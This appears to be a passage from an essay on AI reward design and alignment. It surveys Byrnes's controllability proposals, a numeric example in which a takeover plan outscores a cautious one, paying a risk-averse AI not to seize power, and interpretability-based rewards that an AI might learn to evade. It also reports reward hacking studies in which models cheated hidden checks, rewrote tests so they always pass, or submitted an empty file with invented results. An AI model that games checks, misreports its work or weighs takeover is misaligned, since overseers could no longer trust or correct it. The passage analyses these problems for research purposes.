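Çağatan and Zhao tested a simple version of this problem. In another of their games, the player can take a shortcut that loses points only when a supervisor is present but always counts as a violation in the hidden score. After training, their largest model earned about 40 visible points but a hidden score of only 25. This isn't yet deception, since the models they tested without training took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

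Byrnes has sketched an AI that would want to stay under human control. It would score each plan on how well the plan achieves the task and how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control, then combine the scores. The word "remain" matters because an AI that cared only about the final outcome could seize power now and hand it back later.

The AI's choice of plan also depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose a takeover scores 1 for the task and 0 for control, while a cautious plan scores 0.5 and 1. With equal weights, the cautious plan wins by 0.75 to 0.5. If the task counts for 80 per cent, the takeover wins by 0.8 to 0.6. The AI would also have to apply its learned concept of control correctly to plans unlike any it had seen before, and goals tend to go wrong in such unfamiliar cases.

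Readers of *Reward Function Design* suggested other routes to obedience. One recommended two papers on changing an AI's goal so that it has no incentive to resist shutdown or fool its monitors, but acknowledged that the evidence comes from toy models. The same reader proposed making an AI averse to risk and paying it to cooperate, an idea they credit partly to the philosopher William MacAskill. In its standard form, the AI's utility from wealth w would be

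u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α sets how much it dislikes risk. Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes. If a takeover would succeed with probability q and failure would leave the AI with nothing, a guaranteed payment is better whenever u(w) is greater than q. A fairly small payment might therefore be enough while a takeover is unlikely to succeed. The required payment grows without limit as success becomes certain, however, and the AI has to believe that people will pay. The reader thinks the scheme nearly avoids the problem of wrongly learned goals. That seems too optimistic, because an AI could learn the wrong attitude to risk just as it could learn the wrong goal.

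### Rewards that read internal representations

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what an AI visibly does or what happens in the world. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. The alternative is to base the reward partly on what the AI is thinking, so that planning a lie is unpleasant even if nobody would find out.

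Byrnes believes human social drives already work this way. Suppose a supernatural being offered to buy your spouse a bubble tea if you pressed a button that would destroy a distant planet of peaceful aliens, and nobody would ever know. Most people would refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people mainly when they are physically present, and stops updating this ability when they aren't. If it kept updating, people would gradually learn that they can harm absent friends without consequences for themselves.

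To build this into an AI, engineers would have to find the representation of lying inside a system that had learned its concepts from scratch. The AI might also learn to think in ways that the detector misses, much as people find ways to avoid feeling sympathy. Pausing the detector's learning wouldn't prevent this, because the rest of the AI would still be learning.

Curiosity is one of the few existing rewards that depend on an AI's internal state. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies a related method, intervening on a language model's internal representations to reduce reward hacking. Its test case is a model that can rewrite the tests for its own code so that they always pass. The paper acknowledges that preventing the model from editing the tests would usually be simpler.

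| Approach | What earns reward | Main difficulty | State of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human social drives | A friend's happiness or approval | Nobody has found the circuit, and it may include spite | Hypotheses about the brain |
| Obedience or a narrow task | Approved behaviour and finished work | Supervisors miss some bad behaviour | In wide use, with mostly theoretical fixes |
| Reading representations | Having good intentions | Finding the right representations and preventing evasion | Curiosity rewards and early work on language models |

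These approaches overlap, since Byrnes's version of human social drives depends on reading representations. Part of the field he wants already exists. In the comments on his proposal, he says it includes curiosity rewards and inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from their behavior. He thinks it still lacks a reward function that would make a powerful AI care about people even when it could get away with ignoring them.

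### Is the objective too simple?

Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment is hard because AI's objective is too simple. Developers mostly improve language models by making them bigger, then adjust their behaviour using people's ratings of their answers. Evolution, by contrast, gave animals many opposing drives that limit one another.

Opposing drives can help. A person who wants money also wants to be liked and to avoid pain, which rules out many ways of getting rich. But Chen and Macosko's own examples show that a complex set of drives can fail in the same way as a simple one. People overeat processed sugar because it satisfies a drive that evolved when calories were scarce. Caribou still time their migration by day length, even though climate change has shifted when their food plants grow.

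The content of the drives seems to matter more than their number. Rats have many drives, but none makes them care about human welfare. A language model's objective isn't obviously simple either, because the reward often comes from a large neural network trained on human judgements. Chen and Macosko are probably right that one narrow goal is dangerous, but adding more goals will help only if they are the right ones.

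### How far this applies to language models

Current language models learn from human text before any reward training, so they already have concepts such as honesty and shutdown. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that learning from text gives a model many possible behaviours, and reward training then selects among them. A developer can write a rule in ordinary words and ask another model to judge whether an answer follows it. A brain-like AI that started from scratch would at first have no such concepts, so its reward could not be defined in terms of them.

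Another reader asked Byrnes whether the helpfulness of today's models suggests that developers already know how to make AI docile. He answered that their helpfulness is irrelevant to his argument because brain-like AI would be too different from them. But he thinks his argument about scheming would also apply to a future language model that got most of its ability from reward training.

Some evidence suggests that heavy reward training already makes language models more likely to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 on realistic computing tasks that they could solve honestly or by cheating. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same design and learned from the same text but then received mainly reward training, cheated in 13.9 per cent. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to build a model. It worked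 out that the checker never opened the model, so it submitted an empty file with invented results.

The two models differ in more than the amount of reward training, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, which suggests that other parts of training can keep cheating rare. But models that almost never cheated on these tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Closing obvious loopholes removed nearly 88 per cent of the cheating without reducing the number of tasks solved, though this is less reassuring if an AI finds loopholes that developers can't anticipate.

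Human concepts can help a model understand what a task is for. The model that completed laps in Boat Race did so without any description of the goal. But the same model got a high score by accident on a test of whether an AI resists being switched off. It mistook the tile marking a possible interruption for an object to collect and walked straight into it.

Language also makes some exploits easier to find. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) improved a model's performance by repeatedly rewriting its instructions instead of changing its connections. The rewritten instructions described the exploits in plain words. Deleting those passages made the model behave better and kept the legitimate improvements. A brain-like AI would store most of what it learned in its connections, where developers couldn't simply read it and delete the bad parts.
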